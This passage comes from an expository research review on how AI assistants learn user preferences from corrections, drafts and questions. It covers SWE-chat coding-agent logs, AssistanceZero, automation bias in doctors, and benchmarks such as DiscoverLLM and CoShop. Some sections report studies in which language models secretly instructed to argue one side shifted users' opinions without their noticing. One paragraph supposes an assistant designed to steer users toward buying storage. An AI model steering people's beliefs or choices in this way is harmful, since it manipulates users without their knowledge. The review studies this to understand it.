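For *SWE-chat*, Baumann and colleagues collected almost 18,000 real sessions in which programmers worked with coding agents, which can edit files and run commands. The programmers had installed a tool that logs sessions, and had made the logs public along with their code. In sessions with Claude Code, the most common agent in the collection, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46 percent of prompts. The total was 50.2 percent when interruptions while the agent was working were included. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns.

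The figures are approximate because a language model labelled the prompts. On 100 prompts that people had also labelled, the model chose the right category out of four 67 percent of the time and correctly distinguished pushback from other prompts 79 percent of the time. The users were early adopters working on public code, and about 16 percent of the sessions came from the code repository of the company that makes the logging tool. A programmer who abandons the agent's work entirely may leave no log, so the data probably omit some of the strongest rejections.

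Some pushback reports ordinary bugs rather than a misunderstanding of what the user wanted. But some of the pattern fits the idea that people judge examples more easily than they describe wishes. Work on the visible parts of programs had one of the two highest rates of pushback, at 74 percent. Users also often interrupted when the agent had finished a plan and was about to act on it, which let them correct a draft before the agent had changed any code. The command that ends the planning stage made up 0.1 percent of the agents' actions, but was the last action before 14.7 percent of interruptions.

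Most users who corrected an agent seemed to keep the same goal. Baumann and colleagues classified users as changing their minds about the overall goal in only 4.6 to 8.0 percent of sessions, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who wanted the same thing throughout but kept correcting how the agent did it. This gives some support to methods that assume stable preferences. However, a language model made these classifications too, and users with a stable goal can still be undecided about many details.

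The later version of *SWE-chat* reports that users kept 59.4 percent of the code that agents produced. The earlier version reported 44 percent, and users pushed back or interrupted in 44 percent of turns. The later version covers more than three times as many projects and a different mix of agents, so the higher figure doesn't show that agents improved.

### An assistant that learns when users undo its work

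In the studies by Gao and Misra, the assistant finishes a text before the user edits it. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant that acts alongside the user and learns from what she does, including when she reverses its actions. They used a simplified version of the building game Minecraft. The user has a house plan that the assistant cannot see, and both can place or break blocks. The pair gains a point for each correct action and loses a point for each incorrect one.

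Laidlaw and colleagues treat this as an assistance game, in which the user and the assistant share a goal that only the user knows. There are about $10^{400}$ possible houses, too many to consider one by one. The assistant uses a neural network to predict which type of block belongs in each position and what the user will do next. It then simulates possible sequences of actions and chooses one that is likely to help. Every action by the user changes its predictions. If she breaks a block it placed, it infers that the block was wrong and that similar blocks probably were too.

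Separating prediction from action helped the assistant build more of the house. PPO, a widely used training algorithm that learns both together, produced assistants that built between 0 and 7 percent of it. Most of their early actions were wrong and lost points, so they learned to do little. AssistanceZero, which learns the two separately, built 27 percent with the same simulated user.

The assistant also needed a realistic model of how people act. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses and trained programs to imitate them. The best assistants were trained with simulated users that combined this imitation with planning. Simulated users that only tried to finish the house as efficiently as possible predicted real people's actions poorly, and the assistants trained with them were the least effective. Such an assistant might read too much into a real person's clumsy or unnecessary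 move.

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistant with 16 people, who each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human and with an assistant trained to imitate an expert, in random order. On average, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for the human and 1.7 for the assistant trained by imitation. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone.

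Participants were impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. After they broke one or two wrong blocks, it broke others that were wrong for the same reason. In one example, the assistant built the walls too high, and when the user removed one block from the top, it removed the other excess blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues report this as an observation and do not say how often the assistant extended a correction wrongly.

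This kind of inference is fairly safe with houses, because walls are usually the same height all the way round. The assistant had also trained on many houses, so it had learned which blocks tend to go together. A company's files follow fewer such rules, and wrongly moving a contract can do much more harm than placing a wrong block. Participants could also see the plan they were supposed to build, so the study shows that an assistant can learn a goal from a few reversals when the user already knows that goal. It doesn't test whether trial actions help people form a preference.

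### Treating acceptance as approval

An assistant that learns from corrections also has to decide what their absence means. Suppose it thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its folder tree suits the user. If the tree suits her, she will say nothing 90 percent of the time. If it doesn't and she always checks carefully, she might say nothing only 10 percent of the time. The probability that the tree suits her, given that she is silent, is then

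$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1} \approx 0.93$$

If she is busy and would ignore a bad tree 70 percent of the time, the same calculation gives only 0.66, so the assistant learns very little from her silence. It should therefore look for signs that she examined the tree. If she opened several folders and then found a contract without using the search box, the assistant can infer more from her silence than if she closed the window after two seconds.

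*SWE-chat* shows that users' acceptance of code can be a misleading sign of its quality. When the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the code that went into a project, users kept 65.0 percent of what it produced, compared with 55.9 percent when they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues note that the code could have been better or users could have checked it less carefully. An automatic security scan found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in code that agents wrote almost alone, and 0.15 in shared code. The projects may have differed in other ways, but the comparison gives no reason to treat a high acceptance rate as a sign of quality. People also miss errors in drafts that they do read.

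If the assistant trains on accepted drafts as though the user had approved them, it may repeat a mistake until someone notices. It would be safer to give little weight to a draft she has not clearly examined, much as Shivaswamy and Joachims suggest discarding searches without informative clicks.

### Carrying a one-off fix over to every task

The opposite risk is to learn too much from a correction that she did make. If the user archived Harbour Museum because of a dispute, an assistant that then archives every finished project will hide files her colleagues still use. Gao and colleagues reduce this risk by retrieving preferences only from similar tasks, so that a preference for informal emails to friends is less likely to affect a report to a superior. But the assistant still has to recognize which tasks are similar, and the files may not mention the dispute that set Harbour Museum apart.

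Failing to carry a correction over also causes problems. In one *SWE-chat* session, the agent repeatedly changed the wrong setting for an animation despite the user's corrections. Someone who has to make the same edit every week will reasonably conclude that the assistant isn't learning.

How far the assistant should extend a correction depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose the user would need 11 minutes to archive the other finished projects herself, but if the assistant archived them wrongly, her colleagues would spend 44 minutes searching for them. If $q$ is the probability that she wants them all archived, extending the change saves her $11q$ minutes on average and loses her colleagues $44(1-q)$. The assistant should do it unprompted only if $q$ is above 0.8. Below that, it could leave the other projects where they are and offer to move them, and she could accept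 or decline in a few seconds.

In a shared folder, the assistant should also keep track of who made each correction. If a colleague moves Harbour Museum back to the top level, the user may still want finished projects archived. Averaging the two people's edits could produce an arrangement that neither wants.

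## How a draft can distort the answer it is meant to draw out

An assistant that treats a user's corrections as evidence of what she wants can be misled, because the draft it chose to show her can affect how she reacts. She may stay close to the draft, overlook its mistakes, or adopt its opinions. If the assistant offers her several versions, they may all be nearly the same.

### Staying close to the first example

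Jansson and Smith (1991) gave designers four problems, including a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people and a spill-proof coffee cup. Half of them first saw a picture of an example solution, while the others had only the written problem. According to *Exposure effects in design idea generation*, designers who had seen the example used its features unusually often in all four problems. Both groups produced about the same number of designs, but the example narrowed the range of ideas. Participants even copied its flaws. Later attempts to reproduce the effect had mixed results, and some of the apparent copying may have come from familiarity with common solutions.

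In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI-generated images help people avoid copying an example. Sixty people with some visual design experience were shown an example robot with 14 distinctive features and had 20 minutes to sketch as many different characters as they could for a friendly chatbot. Twenty worked without help, 20 could search Google Images, and 20 could use the image generator Midjourney. Two raters who did not know the study's aims counted how many of the robot's features each sketch repeated.

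The researchers' statistical model estimates that a typical sketch repeated about 3.3 of the 14 features when participants had no help, 4.6 when they could search for images and 4.9 when they could generate them. Searching and generating both seem to have made fixation worse, but the difference between them is too small to show that AI images are more harmful than those found by searching.

The participants' prompts help explain why using Midjourney did not move them away from the example robot. Two thirds of the 117 prompts used words from the written brief or terms related to robots, and 44 percent of the resulting images showed humanoid robots much like the example. Some participants stopped copying the robot but copied Midjourney's images instead. One typed "goddess" and then drew three similar women's faces that closely resembled the generated pictures. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues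 call this "fixation displacement".

The experiment counted similarity as a failure because participants had to produce different ideas. The user of the shared folder needs only one arrangement, and she may keep most of the assistant's draft tree because she likes it. Fixation harms her only when she would have preferred something she never considered. It also slows an assistant's learning from her edits. In coactive learning, if her edits achieve half as much of the possible improvement, the guaranteed upper limit on average regret doubles.

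People writing with AI suggestions seem to have a similar problem. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. The software suggested more text whenever a writer paused, typically for two seconds. Many writers were still working out their own ideas, so they turned to judging the suggestion and built on it. Topics that a suggestion raised were much more likely to appear in the final essay, even after the researchers allowed for text that writers had accepted directly. Some of this overlap may have occurred anyway, because the suggestions continued what people had already begun to write. The writers felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

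### Errors that reviewers let through

Sometimes a user wants the right thing but approves a draft that gets it wrong. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, suggests that fluent and confident language could make this bias more likely, but found no studies that tested the idea directly.

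According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 simulated messages from patients, each with an AI-generated reply to edit and send. Four replies contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of these, and only one dealt with all four. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that the doctors sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unchanged. Ninety percent of the doctors considered the drafts trustworthy.

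These results show that a doctor's approval can be weak evidence that a draft is sound. Four of the 18 drafts, or 22 percent, were faulty. If doctors approve every sound draft and miss two thirds of the faulty ones, 16 percent of the drafts they approve will still be faulty. However, every message came with a draft, so the experiment can't show how many errors the doctors would have made writing on their own.

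Wrong suggestions can also lead experts to make mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. The experiment is better evidence that even experts can be misled than of how often this happens in hospitals, because a real system would probably be wrong less often.

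Clinicians discard many AI drafts in ordinary work. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* followed 100 clinicians who sent 919 messages over 16 weeks. They started from the AI draft 58 percent of the time and kept more than a tenth of its text in 43 percent of those cases, or about a quarter of all messages. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4 percent of drafts. An unused draft can't pass on its errors, but these figures don't show how many errors remained in the drafts people used.

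*For the record*, a review of systems that turn clinical conversations into notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. But it also warns that omissions may be especially hard to catch, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. The folder user would have the same difficulty noticing that a draft tree has no place for insurance papers.

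### Suggestions that change opinions

A draft can also affect what a person believes. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. Two other groups received suggestions from a language model that the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Participants could accept the suggestions word by word or ignore them. Afterwards, all participants answered a survey about their own views.

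People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for it in their writing, and the assistant that opposed it had an equally strong effect in the other direction. The shift was smaller in the survey, where 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group.

Hurry explains only part of the effect on writing. The effect was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, and about half as large among those who took four to six minutes. Participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggested text. Only 10 percent of those who probably already agreed with the assistant noticed that it was one-sided, compared with 30 percent of those who probably disagreed.

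The groups' posts already differed in the first sentence. If the assistant's arguments had gradually persuaded people, their posts should have moved further towards its view as they wrote. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people may partly infer their opinions from what they find themselves writing, but admit that their experiment can't establish the mechanism. The experiment also used a deliberately biased model, so an ordinary assistant would probably have a weaker effect.

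Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues extended this work in 2026, in two experiments with 2,582 people writing about societal issues. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* reports that participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, reports that most participants were unaware of what was happening. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions influenced people more than ready-made arguments did, and warning participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift.

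Warnings may work better when a task has a right answer. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings made people without medical training less likely to adopt an AI system's errors in a simulated medical task. Those participants could compare the AI's advice with the case, whereas someone forming an opinion about social media has no right answer to check the advice against.

The folder user could face this problem if the assistant drafts a guide that says her colleagues must ask permission before creating a top-level folder. She had no opinion about this, but she may begin to think of the rule as her own as she adjusts the wording. If taking part in the writing changes people's minds, inviting her to edit the draft could influence her more than only showing it to her. None of these experiments tested that directly, since they used suggestions that appeared during writing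 instead of complete drafts.

### Versions that are too much alike

Offering several versions reveals a preference only if the versions differ in a way that matters to the user. If an assistant offers a user three folder trees that all group files by client and differ only in their folder names, her choice can't show whether she would rather group files by year. Language models often produce versions this similar.

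Jiang and colleagues' *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) claimed that different models give strikingly similar answers even to open-ended requests. In their best-known example, they asked 25 models, 50 times each, for a metaphor involving time. They reported that the answers formed two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models and disputed that description. They found one dominant comparison and a long list of rare ones. About 80 percent of the 750 answers mentioned a river, while 14 percent mentioned a weaver and 16 percent a pickpocket. Some answers offered several metaphors, but among those with only one, 85 percent used the river. If an assistant drew three of these single-metaphor answers at random, all three would be river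 metaphors about 62 percent of the time, in which case the user's choice among them would not show whether she likes rivers.

Answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. On average across topics, the most common idea made up 48 percent of the answers that could be classified. At that rate, three random drafts would all use the most common idea only about 11 percent of the time. But these answers came from 15 different models, and drafts from a single model may be more alike.

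Schaeffer and colleagues also question how Jiang's team measured similarity. Both teams used software that turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. A score of 1 means that two lists point in exactly the same direction. Jiang's team treated scores above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, but between 20 and 32 percent of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas also scored above 0.8. An assistant that used this score to choose different drafts might reject a river metaphor and a pickpocket metaphor as too similar, while keeping two river metaphors with different wording.

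Nobody has a good human baseline, either. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a group of human writers might also use that metaphor often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them. A common idea may also suit many users well. Similar drafts do the most harm to users with unusual tastes, who never see the option they would have chosen.

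Changing the request can help somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would produce, the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 percent of classifiable answers. But the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise, and many more answers could not be classified. Asking for a list may work better. The models compared time to 37 different things, 26 of which appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors. An assistant could therefore request several different plans in one answer instead of repeating the same request.

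### Discovered or manufactured wants

A draft can hide or alter what a user wants. A more serious objection is that it can create a preference where she had none, which the assistant then mistakes for one it discovered. Suppose the assistant shows her a folder tree that groups files by client. She has never thought about how to group them, likes the tree well enough, and soon considers it the obvious arrangement. The assistant records that she prefers files grouped by client. If it had shown her a tree grouped by year, it might have recorded the opposite with equal confidence.

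Defenders of drafts can reply that people refuse some options, which they would have no reason to do if a draft could make them want anything. The essay writer described by Kim and colleagues, for example, turned down two versions. About a quarter of Jakesch's participants who had an assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and those who probably disagreed with it accepted fewer than others did.

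This reply shows that people have some preferences before they see a draft. The folder user might reject any tree that mixes contracts with photographs, whichever tree she sees first. But she might be equally happy with grouping by client or by year, in which case she could accept whichever the first draft uses. Her refusals rule out the options she dislikes, but they don't prove that she already wanted the one she accepts. Jakesch's participants wrote most of their sentences without the assistant's text, yet their opinions shifted on average.

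One possible test of whether a draft discovered a preference is whether the preference lasts. If the user likes the client tree on Monday and dislikes it by Friday, the assistant probably misread a passing reaction. But a lasting preference is only weak evidence of discovery. After a year of using the client tree, she may prefer it because she knows where everything is, even if she would have been just as happy with the other one. The liking that followed random choices of faces also lasted.

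A better test is whether people make the same choice after seeing different drafts. Jakesch and colleagues' experiment can be read as such a test because it assigned people to assistants at random. The share of people who called social media good for society was ten percentage points higher with the favourable assistant than without one. Apart from sampling error, at least one person in ten therefore answered differently because of the suggestions. The true figure could be higher if some people moved away from the assistant's view and offset others who moved towards it.

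An assistant can't run this test properly on one person, because she can't forget the first draft. It can come closer by starting a later job with a different arrangement. If it shows her a tree grouped by year for another folder and she regroups it by client, that is better evidence that she prefers grouping by client than if she had approved another tree grouped that way. It could also show different first drafts to different members of the team, though with six people it could easily mistake differences in taste for effects of the drafts. The test works only if the drafts differ on the feature in question. If every draft puts templates at the top, people's agreement on that placement doesn't show whether they would have chosen it without the drafts.

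The assistant could also tell the user how the preference arose and ask whether she endorses it. It might say, "I suggested grouping by client before you had mentioned it. Would you like to see another way?" Even if she keeps the grouping, that wouldn't prove she had the preference all along. In Williams-Ceci's experiments, people's attitudes stayed shifted even when they learned about the bias afterwards. Asking her to justify the preference in detail could also distort it, as Wilson's experiments suggest.

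The user's endorsement may still matter because her informed consent permits the assistant to use an arrangement, wherever her preference came from. People pick up many tastes from friends, teachers and shop displays, and do not usually disown them for that reason. Similarly, the user may have no complaint about an arrangement she came to like because the assistant proposed it. She would have a complaint if the storage company had designed the assistant to favour arrangements that keep duplicate files so that she would buy more space. Even with her consent, the assistant should record only what it observed, such as "chose client over year when shown both", and leave the preference open to change in the next job.

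### How well the remedies work

The experiments by Tohidi and Dow give some support to showing several different versions. But more examples don't necessarily prevent fixation. Midjourney gave Wadinambiarachchi's participants four images for every prompt, and their sketches still resembled the original robot more than the sketches of people working alone did. The versions need to differ in their basic idea. It is also unclear whether variety reduces the influence of a biased assistant, which could offer three different arguments for the same side.

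If the user writes something before she sees a draft, the assistant has a record that the draft cannot have affected. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested a version of this with medical experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first on their own and then with AI advice. They had to judge whether the figure was above or below 25 percent. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts changed their answer to match the advice only 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct answer in 38.

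The experts were therefore misled in about 7 percent of assessments. This figure isn't comparable with the radiologists' results, because it includes all the assessments in which the advice agreed with the expert's first answer and so could not have overturned it. Time pressure did not change how often the experts were misled, though it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

Writing first also suits some users better than others. The folder user may know that she can never find signed contracts, and writing that down would help the assistant. But she cannot write down a preference about finished projects if she has never formed one, and asking her to would bring back the open question that the draft was supposed to replace. The assistant could ask only what bothers her about the folder now, and then show a draft. Bhat's interviews suggest that a writing assistant should wait longer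 before offering text, so that people can finish their own thoughts, but the study did not compare different delays.

Deliberately rough drafts may reduce fixation. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues cite work by Cheng and colleagues, who found that people explored more widely when they saw abstract, unpolished or partly finished ideas. They suspect that Midjourney's detailed images made copying more likely, and they recommend simplifying or blurring such images, though they did not test this themselves. Rough drafts are less useful for checking details. A sketch of the folder tree might encourage the user to move things around, but she can't check a contract number that the sketch leaves out.

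Marking assumptions has the least direct evidence, since none of these experiments compared drafts with and without comments. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of clinicians who use AI to write documents, found that they checked an average of 70 percent of the drafted content. Those who trusted the tools more checked less thoroughly, and those who had seen errors before checked more. Some may have sensibly concentrated on the riskiest passages, so the survey doesn't show that the unchecked text was wrong. Comments might help people focus on those passages, but might also encourage them to skip everything else. An assistant also can't mark an assumption it doesn't know it has made, so if it has forgotten insurance papers, no comment in the draft tree will mention them.

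## Showing compared with asking: tests with AI assistants

An assistant that asks before it shows anything avoids many of these distortions, so the case for drafts depends partly on how well asking works. Recent experiments with language models have produced conflicting results on this, largely because they rest on different assumptions about which questions users can answer.

### A simulated user with a tree of wishes

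DiscoverLLM, which Kim and colleagues built for people who haven't yet formed a clear idea of what they want, learns from conversations with a simulated user. The simulated user's wishes form a tree based on a finished work, such as a story. To build the tree, a language model lists the specific requirements that the story meets, rewrites them in increasingly vague terms, and arranges the results by specificity. "Includes an animal" might be at the top of a branch, with "includes a pet" below it and "includes a cat" below that.

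At first the simulated user knows only a few vague wishes, and it can discover a wish only after discovering the one above it. As in the formal model of unformed wants, the assistant can reveal the wish for a pet by asking about one directly or by including one in its reply. Each related option that doesn't match adds to a score, and once the score passes a random threshold, the wish moves one stage closer to discovery. At the middle stage, the user can only hint at the wish, perhaps by asking for a smaller animal.

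In training, a reply earns one point for each wish the user discovers, and loses up to one point for being too long:

$$R(r_t) = \left(|I_{t+1}| - |I_t|\right) - \min\left(\lambda \max(0,\, n_t - \tau),\ 1\right)$$

Here $I_t$ is the set of wishes discovered by turn $t$, $n_t$ is the length of the reply, $\tau$ is the length at which the penalty starts, and $\lambda$ sets how fast the penalty grows. A long reply that offers three stories and reveals two wishes still gets at least one point, while a short question that the user can't answer gets none.

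Kim and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to imitate high-scoring conversations and then to prefer high-scoring replies. They also trained Qwen to maximise the reward directly. They compared the trained models with the original models, with the original models instructed to help users discover what they want, and with CollabLLM, a version of Llama that other researchers had trained to ask follow-up questions. The table gives the percentage of wishes discovered in five turns, excluding wishes that all or none of the models brought out.

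| Model | Stories | Articles | Drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 38.2 | 49.1 | 45.6 |
| Llama, instructed | 37.7 | 43.6 | 40.0 |
| CollabLLM | 37.3 | 45.8 | 43.0 |
| Llama, DiscoverLLM training | 42.4 | 49.0 | 51.6 |
| Qwen, untrained | 35.2 | 40.7 | 47.0 |
| Qwen, instructed | 39.0 | 41.3 | 47.0 |
| Qwen, DiscoverLLM training | 45.2 | 48.2 | 48.7 |

The instruction made Llama worse at all three tasks, with the largest drop on drawings, from 45.6 to 40.0. Llama mostly responded to it by asking clarifying questions that the simulated users could not answer. Qwen responded by offering concrete options, and its scores rose or stayed the same. On stories, the most successful version of Qwen mixed turns that explored several possibilities with turns that developed one, rather than offering options at every turn.

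Discovering more wishes did not always lead to a better result. Llama's final stories satisfied 30.0 percent of the users' most specific wishes before DiscoverLLM training and 28.4 percent after it. For drawings, the share rose from 32.5 to 37.0 percent.

The simulator is built on the assumption that open questions fail, so Llama's lower scores are not evidence that real people can't answer them. Kim and colleagues varied the simulator in four ways, for example by having other language models play the user, and DiscoverLLM still did better. None of these variations let the simulated user answer an open question about an undiscovered wish.

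They also recruited 75 people online to write a story, poem or personal essay with one of three versions of Qwen. Of those who used DiscoverLLM, 84 percent rated the interaction 8 or higher out of 10, compared with 80 percent for the untrained model and 72 percent for the instructed one. These percentages fit groups of 25, which would make them 21, 20 and 18 people, a difference of one person between DiscoverLLM and the untrained model.

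The instructed Qwen had done better than the untrained one at stories in the simulation, but fewer people rated it highly. Some complained that it wasted time before starting. The difference was two people and could easily be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that a model that does well in simulation will also do well with people. Participants also found some of DiscoverLLM's options overwhelming or rather standardized.

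Kim and colleagues found that users genuinely reversed a preference in only 4 of the 75 conversations. This somewhat supports their assumption that users keep the preferences they discover, at least during a task that took about 15 minutes on average. People might change their minds more often over a longer project, or when the result matters more to them.

### Shoppers who don't know what to look for

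Shopping is harder still for an assistant that relies on questions, because buyers may not know which features exist. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) tested this in *Beyond expert users* with CoShop, a benchmark in which a simulated shopper has one target item in a catalogue of tens of thousands. What the shopper can say depends on whether a feature is a search, experience or credence feature. The assistant can learn a preference about a search feature by asking, but it has to show examples to learn one about an experience feature, and it has to explain a credence feature.

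On average, a clothes shopper starts with preferences about 4 of the target's 37 features, and a film shopper starts with preferences about fewer than 2 of 88. The assistant has five turns, during which it may ask up to 20 questions and show up to 10 items. It then searches the catalogue and recommends five items, and the shopper picks one. The pair succeeds only if that item is the target.

None of the five models tested succeeded more than 56 percent of the time with clothes, films or books. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3 percent of the time when it received all the preferences at the start, but only 27.6 percent when it had to learn them in conversation. It was therefore good at searching but did not learn enough about what the shopper wanted. Some reports also left out or misdescribed features, so the shopper could not recognize the target even when it was on the list.

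These results depend heavily on how the benchmark classifies features. On average, only about 6 of a garment's 37 features and 9 of a film's 88 count as ones a shopper can discuss when asked, so an assistant that only asks questions is bound to do badly. Some classifications are also doubtful. The most common experience features include whether a garment is waterproof, though most people could say whether they want a waterproof coat without seeing one. The most common credence features include the name of a book's author. The benchmark also counts any item other than the target as a failure, though real shoppers might be happy with a different one.

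Saracay and colleagues checked their basic assumptions with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. The researchers asked about ten features, one at a time. Participants could state a preference, ask to see examples or ask for an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once, and 44 percent asked for both examples and explanations. Participants stated a preference 85 percent of the time after seeing examples they had requested and 75 percent of the time after an explanation.

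This is better evidence than the benchmark provides that some questions are too hard for people to answer unaided. But any written preference counted as a success, even one the participant had made up on the spot, and no comparison group received the same question again without help. Few features needed an explanation. Only gender fell into the same category for every participant, so an assistant can't rely on a fixed list of questions that people can answer.

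### Experiments that favour asking

*Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models* (Tix, 2024) reports an early test. Visitors to a website requested a short document, such as a letter to parents about a school robotics club, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo or Gemini Pro asked them three follow-up questions. The site then showed each user two documents side by side, one based on the request and the answers, and the other on the request alone. In 71 comparisons, users preferred the document that used their answers 41 times, preferred the other 25 times, and had no preference 5 times.

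Tix reports a p-value of 0.028, but this is consistent only with a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that questions make documents worse. A two-sided test on the 66 comparisons with a preference gives a value between 0.06 and 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Tix also told the model to add creative insights to the version based on the answers but gave no such instruction for the other, which may explain some of the preference.

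Users could then revise either document up to three times. In the 36 cases where they did, 18 preferred the version based on the answers and 13 preferred the other. Among users with a preference, the share who favoured the question-based version fell only from 62 to 58 percent. The difference between 18 and 13 is far from significant, but the smaller number of cases could explain much of the loss of significance, so this result is weak evidence that corrections made up for the missing questions.

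The users' comments suggest that questions can also help people decide what they want. In the exit survey, 74 percent agreed that answering the questions had made them think about their request in new ways. Users valued thought-provoking questions more than requests for simple facts, such as the name of an organization, which they could easily add to a draft themselves.

In a larger experiment, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (*Social Media Feed Elicitation*, 2026) asked 400 people to design feeds of posts from the social network Bluesky. Everyone first described a feed in their own words. Half then answered questions from a language model, while the others wrote a second description guided by instructions that covered similar points. Participants compared the feeds from their two attempts without knowing which was which.

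Among those who answered questions, 48 percent preferred the resulting feed, 29 percent preferred the one from their original description, and 23 percent were neutral. The other group, who read a list of things to consider, was split almost evenly between its two feeds. Answering questions about those things therefore helped more than reading a list of them.

The interviewer asked about the purpose of the feed, then its topics, and finally the qualities of a good post, giving examples throughout. For instance, it asked how sharp the humour should be, with choices from light and playful to "full-on spicy takes". Popowski and colleagues call the interview "an abstracted form of prototyping" because it makes people consider posts they might otherwise not think about until they saw the feed. Their result supports questions that contain examples but provides little evidence about open questions.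 Questions with examples also earn credit in Kim's simulator.

Part of the improvement may have come from the model turning people's answers into a detailed specification, with grades for different kinds of posts and a list of things to penalize. The other feeds used people's own descriptions, which a model might have improved by expanding them without asking anything. The experiment also didn't include people who corrected a sample feed, so it can't show that an interview works better than a draft.

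### How many questions to ask

People pay for each question with their time, and the answers to some questions make others unnecessary. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, analyse this trade-off with a simple model. A result has $n$ yes-or-no features, about which the assistant asks $k$ questions and guesses the rest. If $B$ of its guesses are wrong, the user's utility is

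$$U = n - k - B$$

so one question costs her as much as one wrong guess. Users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes, but on each feature they have some chance of departing from their group's usual preference. The assistant knows how large the groups are and how often people depart from them.

Suppose ten details of a shared folder are undecided, such as whether it has a separate archive or a folder for templates. One group of users wants all ten features, and the other group wants none. The table shows the average utility when the assistant makes the best possible guesses.

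| Size of the groups | Chance of departing from the group on each detail | No questions | One question | Two questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10 percent | 5.00 | 7.38 | 6.56 |
| Equal | 40 percent | 5.00 | 4.68 | 4.16 |
| 90 and 10 percent of users | 10 percent | 8.20 | 7.38 | 7.02 |

When the groups are equal and people rarely depart from them, the assistant can infer a good deal about the other nine details from one answer. A second answer improves its guesses too little to justify asking a second question. If people often depart from their group, even one question isn't worthwhile, because the assistant can infer little else from the answer.

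Asking nothing is also best on average when nine users in ten belong to the same group, because the assistant can give everyone what the majority likes. It then gets nine of the ten details right on average for a user in the large group, but only one for a user in the small group. The assistant's first draft would have the same bias, and any average of users' ratings would make it look like a success.

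Park and colleagues therefore also consider goals that give more weight to the users who are worst off. They tested this on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, treating each person's top two as liked and the rest as not liked. When each question counted as 0.3 of a wrong guess, asking four questions gave the highest average utility. As aversion to inequality increased, the best number rose to nine, and then to all ten. In their theoretical model, however, extreme aversion to inequality can make it best to ask nothing.

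The model assumes that users answer every question correctly. It also ends once the assistant has produced a result, so a user with unusual tastes can't correct a bad guess. A draft might serve her better than the model predicts if she could fix several details with one easy correction. But if correcting the draft is so much work that she would settle for what most users want, the assistant has more reason to ask first.

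### Clarifying beforehand or correcting afterwards

The closest direct comparison comes from agents that operate desktop software. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, used OSWorld, a collection of computer tasks checked by a script. An instruction can omit a file name or format that the script requires. The researchers either clarified the instruction before the agent started or let the agent retry after a failure, up to five times. When it retried, the agent received either only a message that it had failed or specific feedback about what was wrong. The table gives the share of runs that succeeded.

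| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction, one attempt | 0.576 | 0.702 | 0.508 |
| Clarified instruction, one attempt | 0.681 | 0.731 | 0.555 |
| Original instruction, retries after a bare verdict | 0.645 | 0.732 | 0.623 |
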